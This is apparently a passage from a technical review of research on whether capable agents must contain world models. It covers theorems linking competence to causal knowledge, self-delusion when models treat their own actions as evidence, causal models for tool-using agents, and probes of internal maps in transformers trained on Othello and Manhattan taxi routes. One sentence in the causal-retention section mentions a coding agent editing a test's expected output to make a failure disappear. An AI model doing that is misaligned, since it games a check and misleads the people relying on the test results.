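Few agents are reliable at every goal of a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent cannot stay within any fixed failure rate as goals get longer, at least if it follows a fixed rule that looks only at the current state and the goal. This is because shortfalls compound. If an agent succeeds at some task 90% as often as the best possible agent, it succeeds at seven repetitions in a row at most 48% as often. This undercuts the 2025 paper's claim that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The inference is valid, but an imperfect agent that follows such a rule can't meet its condition at unlimited depth.

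Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They offer the agent a choice between exactly r openings in n tries and exactly r + 1. With the sticky door and ten tries, the switch again comes at r = 7, and their estimate is (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), or 0.68. If the agent's failure rate δ on goals about this transition is below 0.5, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

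For a perfect agent and ten tries, this bound is 0.045, much better than 0.145. However, the term containing P does not shrink as n grows. For the sticky door and δ = 0.1, the 2025 bound becomes tighter after about 300 tries.

To establish that the agent is competent, their algorithm also needs the true probability of the transition, or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. It certifies the transition only if that probability falls within the range implied by the agent's choices, so some of the accuracy is built into the check. An auditor can use the method to check an agent against facts the auditor already has, but not to discover how an unknown environment works.

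Such an audit can still be useful. In a maze with 625 positions, the researchers tested agents that planned with incomplete models learned from random walks. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops.

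This patchy picture fits language-model agents, whose success at a web task may depend on a single step such as logging in. It also makes failures hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues prove that where an agent does badly, one can construct a wrong model of the environment under which the same behaviour would be competent. An observer therefore can't tell from poor behaviour alone whether the agent had a bad model or planned badly with a good one.

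### What changes in the environment demand

The results so far vary the agent's goals but keep the environment's rules fixed. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), examines what an agent must know to cope when the environment itself changes. The agent makes a single decision based on some observations. Interventions fix or shift one or more variables in the environment, and the agent learns which change has occurred. It must then decide well without practice under the new conditions.

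If the agent decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the causal network among all the variables that affect its success. Richens and Everitt recover the network by varying the mixture and finding where the best decision switches. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links. The result fails only in finely tuned cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of an outcome but never its average.

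The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge the patients' risks correctly from the first day, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The theorem implies that a medical AI with the same ability would need a similar causal model.

An agent that copes with new environments needs causal knowledge that a table of transition probabilities does not contain. If a server's disk fills up and its website goes down in the same step, the table may give the probability of both events without showing which caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

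The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This holds for diagnosing a patient, but the theorem does not cover actions that change the environment, such as editing a file, which matter most for agents. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such actions, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they have not proved it. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the agent can handle interventions on every variable in the environment.

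*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that even a perfect transition table is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a push and a kick each open the door 70% of the time. The table doesn't show whether a kick would have worked when a push failed, though it would if every action had one certain result. If hidden facts influence both the action and its result, the table may not even describe the effects of interventions.

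### When the agent cannot see the state

The 2025 paper left open what an agent must know if it sees only part of its environment. Its proof fails in that case because the agent's chance of success becomes a mixture over all the states it might be in, so its choices no longer isolate a single transition.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the state and to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two first moves would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choice would reveal nothing. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The robot only has to know which result is more likely. It can make the right first move and then act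 at random, and its actions will eventually include the ten pushes, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this is strange and traces it to goals that refer to the true state of the environment. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because acting at random would no longer be the best strategy.

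Nayebi avoids the problem by having the agent bet on what it will observe if it carries out a given sequence of actions. A plain bet reveals only whether the probability of an outcome is above or below one half. Estimating the probability itself requires the agent to choose between the bet and each of a series of lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 0.05. These results require low regret only on average over many bets, so they still hold if the agent does badly on a few.

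Nayebi also proves a theorem about memory, which is more relevant to the dispute over running state. For example, in the file system built by Mouseli and Moayedi, two records could both end with the message that a job has toggled the lock on a file, but the file was locked before the message in one record and unlocked in the other. The agent has to bet on whether it can now move the file. If its memory is the same after both records, it will bet the same way in both cases, or with the same probabilities, and do badly in at least one.

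Suppose the two success probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half, each at least γ away from it, and let q be how often the agent's memory merges two histories that call for such opposite bets. The theorem shows that the agent's regret, averaged over the pairs of histories, is at least 2γq/(1 + 2γ). For example, if moving the file succeeds with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after the other, and the memory always merges them, the agent's success rate is on average at least 44% below the best possible rate.

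A capable agent must therefore remember any distinction that matters for what it does next. But "memory" here means any function of the history, including the complete record, so Carl's list of events can satisfy the theorem just as well as Bea's table. The theorem constrains the agent more once a program replaces the record with a summary. If two histories that call for opposite actions produce the same summary, the agent will do badly after at least one of them, no matter how good the model reading the summary is.

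### How far language-model agents meet the conditions

A coding agent violates most of the original assumptions. It sees the output of its commands, not the whole file system. It can delete a file that has no backup or send an email, after which no sequence of actions can restore the earlier state. Other people edit the same files and websites change, so the transition probabilities don't stay fixed. The agent also usually chooses tokens partly at random, though the later theorems allow for that.

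Competence is harder to check because the theorems compare an agent with the best possible one, and nobody can compute the best possible success rate for an open-ended job such as repairing a large program. The experiments by Richens's and Lu's groups used small artificial environments and agents with explicit models, not language models. Language-model agents may still have a model of what their actions do. An agent that reliably finishes long tasks in a terminal very probably has fairly accurate information about common commands, and the average-case results make this more plausible. They also count against the claim that intelligent action needs no world model at all. But the theorems don't prove that today's language-model agents have world models, and support that conclusion only by analogy.

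Even an agent that met every condition might not keep a running state. In the 2025 theorem, the environment supplies the current state at each step. After its first move, the robot can choose each action based only on what it sees now, without even counting how often the door has opened. The outsider reads the answer from the first move, before the robot has pushed anything. That move reveals what the robot knew before the run about how the door tends to behave, not whether the door is open at a given moment.

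The theorem also does not determine how the agent makes its choices. A table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy it too. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

For the same reason, these theorems do not conflict with the limit on fixed-depth transformers, which is about working out the current state from a long list of events. An agent could know exactly what every command does to a file and still run the wrong one because it has lost track of what the file contains.

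## Why a state update needs to separate causes from evidence

An agent with a complete record can still get the current state wrong if it treats its own actions as evidence about facts it never observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and traces it to the way models learn from records of what people did. These models correctly learn that people's actions reveal what they know. Someone who walks straight to one drawer out of twenty probably knows what is in it. When the model chooses a drawer itself, its choice reveals nothing about the contents. But both choices look the same in the text, so the model may continue as if it had known what was in the drawer.

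### The prize and the frog

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand.

Let A be the chosen box. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it can work out where the prize is from Bayes' rule:

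P(prize in 1 | A = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

Each product is the probability of one arrangement times the probability that the expert would open box 1 given that arrangement. Certainty is justified here because the expert never opens the wrong box.

Now the model has to act in the expert's place. In the records the expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks at random and gets box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, though it would have been just as certain about box 2. The correct calculation replaces the expert's probability of opening box 1 with the model's own, which is 0.5 wherever the prize is:

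P(prize in 1 | do(A = 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The expert does not have to be perfect for this to go wrong. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, watching the expert open box 1 gives

P(prize in 1 | A = 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

while P(prize in 1 | do(A = 1)) is still 0.5. A model that confuses the two expects to win nine times out of ten and wins five.

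In this game the mistake lasts only until the box is open. It can last much longer when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The expert pulls the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best starts with a probability of 0.20 for each. Their figures imply the following probabilities that machine 3 is the best after the model has pulled it once:

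| How the model treats its own pull | If machine 3 pays nothing | If machine 3 pays out |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like an expert's pull | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| As an intervention | 0.08 | 0.43 |

A model that counts its own pull as evidence becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best one, even when the machine pays nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull a machine if it is the best one, while a failure is only three times as likely if it is not, so the pull outweighs the failure. Ortega's group published three simulated runs in which the model treated its pulls as evidence and three in which it treated them as interventions, with twenty pulls per run. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three evidence runs. In one of those two, it pulled machine 3 nineteen times and won five of its twenty pulls. In all three intervention runs, it was mostly pulling the best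 machine by the end.

Text generation has the same structure. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a language model that has to name a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the model's input. People who name an author in writing have usually looked it up, so the model may then treat Maxwell's authorship as established. A coding agent would make the same mistake if it wrote "the bug is in the parser" as a guess and then spent forty steps repairing the parser.

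### When the two calculations agree

The two calculations differ in the same way that seeing Ana reach into a box differs from reaching in oneself. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In its example, the season affects both how long a garden sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Turning the sprinkler on by hand deletes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler but no others, so the fact that the sprinkler is on is not evidence about the season or the rain.

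An agent should therefore treat the results it receives as evidence and its own actions as interventions. It can still learn from what its actions bring about, but not from the fact that it chose them. To apply this rule, the agent needs to know what causes what. If an assistant waits for the model to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box, the records could look the same, but the choice now determines where the prize is, so P(prize in 1 | do(A = 1)) is 1.

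Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model to follow the rule. The model picks an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals the right one. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the expert's action, but the record continues from the action the model took. Because the model's own choices during this training are unrelated to the hidden fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence about that fact. The method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings are not enough, because if the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model picks box 2, the recording does not show what would have followed. In 2021 Ortega's group considered learning the right behaviour from recordings alone an open problem.

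As with Ana's unrecorded peeking, the problem arises only when the record omits something that influenced both the action and its outcome. If the records include the prize's location, a model that reads them gets the same answer from conditioning and from intervening. The two answers are also nearly the same if the observations indirectly reveal the hidden fact. The record of a coding session includes much of what the programmer acts on, such as the code and the error messages, but not what the programmer learned in a meeting or remembers from last year's outage. Self-delusion is therefore more likely when a model guesses about something it hasn't looked up than when it acts on a file it has just read.

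### Training on the model's own actions

A larger model or more recordings would not help, because even a perfect predictor of the expert makes this mistake. Douglas and colleagues argue that training the model on its own actions does help, and that this requires no expert. The model's guesses are often wrong, so by training on records of them, it can learn that its guesses are not evidence.

They tested this with a padlock that has fifteen switches. The correct settings of the first ten never change, but those of the last five are random in each game. A small transformer learned from games by experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the first ten settings but only guess the rest, and because the experts' final flips had always opened the lock, it predicted that its own would too. The researchers measured how far its predictions about the lock opening were from the truth using the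 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. After further training on its own games, including the failures, the divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock only slightly more often than before (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), so the further training mainly improved its judgement of whether it had succeeded.

The same paper describes a related error about future actions. In its example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners will start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though after a first diamond it would always choose two more and win. It treats its first card as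 evidence that a random player will choose the next two. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of games that start with a diamond from one third to one half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that continuing this process leads to optimal play.

Reinforcement learning for language models also trains them on their own actions, so it should help. But it can correct a false assumption only if that assumption lowers the reward. For example, a model that keeps giving "Maxwell" as the research paper's author loses no reward if nobody checks who wrote it.

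Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested for one symptom of self-delusion, repeating earlier actions regardless of their results. They gave Gemma 2 models, open models from 2024, a history of button presses in which one button appeared up to a hundred times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own reasoning and actions cut the rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high for long histories. The repetition fits self-delusion, but a model that merely copies frequent words would do the same.

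An agent that keeps pulling the wrong slot machine may have misread its own pulls as evidence, or it may have learned in training that exploring is seldom worthwhile. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on slot-machine problems, by reinforcement learning or by imitating an expert algorithm, did about as well as classical algorithms but were more likely than models without this training to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

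A more direct test is whether a model becomes more confident just from seeing its own answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or hid it, and could also include advice attributed to another model. Without advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden. Showing the answer gave the model no new information, but it was then overconfident by 0.21 on average and never changed its answer. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it switched in 85% of cases if that answer was hidden and in 39% if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change answers they could see.

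Gemma was not simply copying the visible answer. When the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one in a simple task of picking the even number, Gemma changed it in about three quarters of cases. The result also doesn't fit the simplest account of self-delusion, in which a model treats every answer in its text as coming from someone who knows, because the effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma evidently distinguished its own answers from others' but gave more weight to its own, even though its own answer added no new information and another model's would have been at least some evidence.

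A similar effect occurs within written reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that the move it currently favoured was correct. The average probability of that move rose from 0.757 to 0.989. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. In ordinary text, a sentence confirming a move usually follows a check of the grid, so it is normally good evidence that the move is correct, but here no check had taken place.

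OpenAI and Google had already used reinforcement learning on GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemma 3, so reinforcement learning does not reliably stop a model from treating its own statements as evidence. All three models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which have had much more training on long tasks where a wrong guess eventually causes a failure. That training should reduce the problem wherever the failures are visible, but these experiments can't show by how much.

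### Payment and shipment

Hidden causes also mislead an agent that learns from logs how its environment works. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) considers agents that operate linked services, such as those of an online shop. The shop's log may show that payment always precedes shipment. Payment might authorise shipment, it might reserve stock and the reservation might start the shipment, or a hidden trigger such as a fraud check might cause both. A model trained on the log can predict the next entry equally well in all three cases. But if the agent marks an unpaid order as paid, the order ships in the first case, ships only if there is stock in the second, and does not ship in the third.

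Song and Cai derive a minimum error for a model that has learned perfectly from such logs and then has to predict the effect of an intervention. In a linear system with normally distributed noise, its expected squared error is at least

γ²‖Vμ‖²,

where γ is the strength of the hidden factor's effect on the outcome, μ is how far the factor's average differs between observing the action and performing it, and V translates that difference into the units of the outcome. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that priority customers get their parcels two days sooner and that staff usually charge their cards early. If 90% of the early payments in the log come from priority customers, who make up 30% of all customers, a model without access to customer status will overestimate the benefit of charging a random customer early by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 days. The squared error is then at least 1.44, and more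 logs of the same kind won't reduce it.

The mistake can grow, shrink or cancel out as it passes from one service to the next. In simulations built to match the theory, increasing the hidden factor's strength from 0 to 1 raised the squared error of the model trained on logs from 0.043 to 16.3. The error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. The advantage was smaller when the observed action revealed more about the hidden factor, as we would expect from the prize-or-frog argument.

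An agent can find the real links by acting and watching what follows. Song and Cai prove that the chance of missing a link falls exponentially with the number of trials. For example, if each of ten links appears in 40% of trials, fourteen trials per link are enough to find all ten with 95% probability. But the guarantee covers only missed links. Their rule accepts a link after one successful trial, so a coincidence mistaken for a success could add a false link.

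Their system, CausalCompose, uses the links it finds to check each action that the language model proposes. It looks for missing prerequisites, predicts the effects on other services, has the model revise doubtful actions, and compares the prediction with the result. They tested it in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

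| What the agent had | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model based on past sequences of events | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal links | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true links helped a lot in the shop, where the tools have explicit preconditions and effects. In ALFWorld, agents with the true links completed only one more task out of 134 than agents with no world model, and in the airline domain they did worse than agents given past sequences. Song and Cai conclude that causal structure helps most in structured tool environments, while agents in dialogues and stories often ignore a bare list of links unless a short cue makes it relevant to the decision. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal without changing the links raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true links and from 45%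 to 60% for agents with discovered links. A reminder of the goal might also help an agent that has no causal information, so the links may not account for the whole gain.

Besides adding causal knowledge, CausalCompose checks actions before they run and feeds the results back. In a separate comparison, immediate feedback alone raised success from 45% to 55%. Removing one instruction from the prompt of a closely related version lowered its result in the shop by about six points. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. The runs cost about one to three cents each, which suggests a cheap language model, and a stronger one might make better use of a bare list of links or need it less. The table supports the modest conclusion that an agent can have correct causal information in its context and still gain little from it.

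### What knowing why adds

An agent that knows only what changed can report that an order is paid and the parcel has left. If it also knows why, it can predict the effect of an action that nobody has tried. Suppose the shop begins to accept payment after delivery. No past order shows what will happen to an unpaid one, but an agent can predict that these orders will get stuck if it knows that payment authorises shipment, or that they won't if it knows that a fraud check triggers both payment and shipment. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent needs this kind of knowledge to cope with every change in its environment.

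Knowing which facts are causes and which are evidence also stops an agent from acting on a symptom. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a reading always matches the thing it measures, observation alone can't show which of them an action affects directly. A shop's status page may always agree with the warehouse, but changing the page to "shipped" does not move the parcel. A coding agent makes the same mistake if it edits a test's expected output to make a failure disappear.

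To undo an error, an agent must reverse the error's effects as well as restore the old value. Suppose the agent has charged the wrong customer. It can refund the money, but if the payment authorised a shipment, it must also stop the parcel. If the shipment had a separate cause, stopping the parcel would be a second error.

Sometimes an agent learns much later that a step went wrong, for example that a payment never cleared. It then has to decide which of its later conclusions still hold. The receipt and the sales total may be wrong, but the customer's address is unaffected. Likewise, when a coding agent edits a function, earlier test results for code that uses the function are out of date, but those for unrelated code are not. An agent that doesn't know which conclusions are affected could recheck everything, which is safe and often practical in a small project. In a large project this is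 slow, and rechecking can't undo some actions, such as sending an email based on a wrong total.

Doing well at a task does not guarantee that an agent has kept this kind of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to identify which action affects what from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The probe scored 0.958 on the original rules, but only 0.583 after they changed how long the effects took to appear. They argue that an agent should store each rule as a separate entry, listing the action, the circumstances, the thing affected, the new value and the delay, so that it can correct one entry without changing the rest. They also tried such corrections on TD-MPC2, a learned world model for controlling simulated robots. With five example states for each actuator (a motor or joint), correction raised the share of effects whose direction the model predicted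 correctly from 5.7% to 94.8%, without worsening its predictions for unchanged actuators.

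## Internal maps in transformers trained on a single environment

The clearest evidence about what a network tracks comes from small transformers trained on one environment, such as a board game. Researchers know the true state of that environment at every step and can read and edit all of the network's hidden states. Several of these networks contain an accurate map of their environment and use it. One of them, trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, makes mistakes that seemed to prove it had no coherent map until a second group examined its hidden states.

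### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had placed a disc. The network was not given the rules and never saw a board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

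A probe read the contents of the squares from the hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited the hidden states until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

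A simple linear probe had failed at this task, so the more elaborate probe might have computed part of the answer itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed that doubt by training a linear probe to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. This change raised the linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

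They also found that the hidden states encode which discs the latest move has flipped. When they subtracted this signal for one disc, the network's predictions averaged 0.49 errors against the legal moves for a board where that disc had not flipped, down from 1.69 without the subtraction. The network therefore represents both the board and the latest change to it. But it can't build the board by applying one move after another, because a game lasts up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It also doesn't always need the whole board, since from about the middle of the game it often had the right legal moves at a lower layer than the one where the full board became readable.

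### Belief states

The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board. But in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied sources whose tokens only partly reveal their state. One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1. If you start reading at an unknown point and see a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. Your belief state is then a 2/3 probability that the random digit comes next and a 1/3 probability that the fixed 0 does. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random one, so you know that a 0 follows.

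In general, write η for the row of probabilities, one for each state the source might be in, and T⁽ˣ⁾ for the table of probabilities that the source emits token x while moving from one given state to another. The updated belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai's group trained small transformers on two harder sources. The first has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's final-layer activations reproduced that fractal. The second source emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Some of its belief states give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for later ones. The network represented these belief states differently, but the researchers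 could detect the difference only by combining activations from all layers. Training a network to predict the next token can therefore make it keep information that is useful only for later predictions.

The researchers did not test how the network computes its belief states. The formula allows either method from the story of Bea and Carl, applying the tables as the tokens arrive or multiplying them all together when the answer is needed.

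### Combining events in pairs

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did look at the method. They trained small language models, mainly from the Pythia (2023) and GPT-2 (2019) families, on lists of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement the model had to give the current order, the same problem as Ana's swaps.

If a network updated one item at a time, each extra layer would let it solve lists one item longer, whereas combining items in pairs would double the length with each layer. Both probes and activation patching showed the doubling. For the patching, the researchers changed the first item of a list, then restored the original hidden states for a stretch of tokens at the start. The stretch needed to bring back the original answer grew exponentially with layer depth. The researchers found no sign of one-at-a-time updating.

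Some of the networks first used a shortcut. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the overall result is odd if the list contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. This rules out half of the possible orders, and the networks then used pairing to choose among the rest. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a network learned. Networks that used the shortcut generally did worse on longer lists, but both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly.

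Like Bea, these networks had the current order ready after every event, but they did not compute it from the previous order, so they resemble neither Bea nor Carl. Their training also supplied the correct order after every item, which ordinary text doesn't do. Shuffling five objects is also an especially hard kind of tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) puts updates that simply overwrite a value, such as setting a file to "locked", in an easier class.

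### The Manhattan taxi

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a larger environment, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated the routes using records of New York taxi rides. Each training sequence listed a start and a destination, then compass directions such as N or SW, and then an end mark. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third, with 48 layers, on random walks.

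All three did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

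They therefore tested whole routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The random-walk network passed this test in half of the cases, and the other two networks passed in a tenth or fewer. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 of each network's routes, adding a false street only where a route made an illegal turn. The random-walk network's map had streets that left intersections in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

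Detours also reduced the share of valid routes. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with another legal turn, the shortest-path network's share fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network was far less affected, but its share fell to 51% when they replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability. They concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". The same tests supported the earlier Othello result. The network trained on random games passed almost perfectly, whereas one trained on championship games failed.

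### The map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the random-walk network by looking at its hidden states. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection in hidden-state space. They then took the taxi's position to be the intersection whose average was closest to the current hidden state. At layer 18, this method was right on at least 90% of new visits for 99.6% of intersections.

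An edit showed that the network uses this position. The researchers placed the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its actual intersection, and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

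A map also needs streets, which the researchers tested for in two ways. First, they inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which of 4,516 intersections had its representation strengthened most in the hidden states. For 76.6% of the streets tested, it was the intersection the street leads to. Second, they trained linear probes to predict from ordinary rides where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi did not take. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections excluded from their training. The lower score on the first test need not mean that streets are missing, because that test gives the network only one earlier position, and the network normally uses many.

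This reliance on earlier positions bears on the dispute about running state. Beckmann and colleagues removed information from the hidden states of earlier tokens just before the last token could read it. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the earlier positions reduced the accuracy of the position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%, while removing the earlier moves only reduced it to 99.0%. With only the last six positions intact, accuracy was 91.7%. The network therefore computes the taxi's location mainly from its recent positions, much as Bea would, rather than by adding up all the moves since the start.

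But the network can't do this strictly one move at a time, because that would take a layer per move, and the thirtieth position is already readable at layer 18. It must handle several moves at once, and the experiments don't show how. Pure pairing, as in the permutation networks, would be awkward here because where three moves lead depends on where the taxi starts, so their combined effect would need an entry for each of thousands of intersections.

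To reach a destination, the network uses its knowledge of the streets and what the researchers call a goal compass, a circular pattern in the hidden states that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way, with a median error of 18.1° over up to twelve moves. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

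### Why a good map produced bad routes

The directions for the 4,516 intersections overlap, because 90% of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. On average, a direction is 48.1° from its nearest neighbour, so a signal for one intersection also registers at about two thirds of its strength for that neighbour. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, the neighbour registers at about 333, and unrelated activity has to raise the neighbour by 167 relative to the true intersection to overtake it. If the signal drops to 244, the median in one class of wrong turns, a difference of 81 is enough. The unrelated activity measured was typically between 50 and 90, so it is unlikely to cause an error at a signal strength of 500 but can at 244.

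The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination. This was rare in training because the rides usually covered short distances, with a median of nine moves between start and destination, compared with 32 for the routes used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues generated more rides like those used for the map, only 5.4% of positions were at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, but 57.4% of illegal turns occurred at these positions. Detours create the same situation by moving the taxi away from its destination.

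Results on the test with two routes to one intersection also depended on distance. In all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, the hidden states identified the correct intersection after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, which shows that the errors arose in the long continuations.

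Most slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If a wrong intersection briefly becomes strongest, the next move is usually legal at the true one too, and the window of recent positions can then correct the error. On a sample of difficult rides, the network recovered from about two thirds of its slips within five moves. An illegal turn becomes likely when the signal is so weak that an intersection with different exits becomes strongest. Several wrong intersections can also combine to cause an illegal turn, even while the true intersection is still strongest.

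As a check, the researchers added the direction for the correct intersection after every move. The share of difficult rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their own run of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of the position therefore explains most of the illegal turns but only some of the detour failures.

So bad behaviour does not prove that a network lacks a map. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. It is much better supported for the other two networks, in which only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the criterion, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk network. In the shortest-path network, a trained probe could still read the position 92.3% of the time, but edits based on that probe produced the intended turn in only 20.5% of cases.

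An accurate map also doesn't guarantee that a network will use it reliably. Beckmann and colleagues also examined two narrower networks from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), trained on the same random walks. Their maps were about as accurate as the larger network's, but they lost track of the taxi's position at most about a third as often and handled detours better. They had also gone through the training data six times instead of once, so the narrower design may not explain all of the difference.

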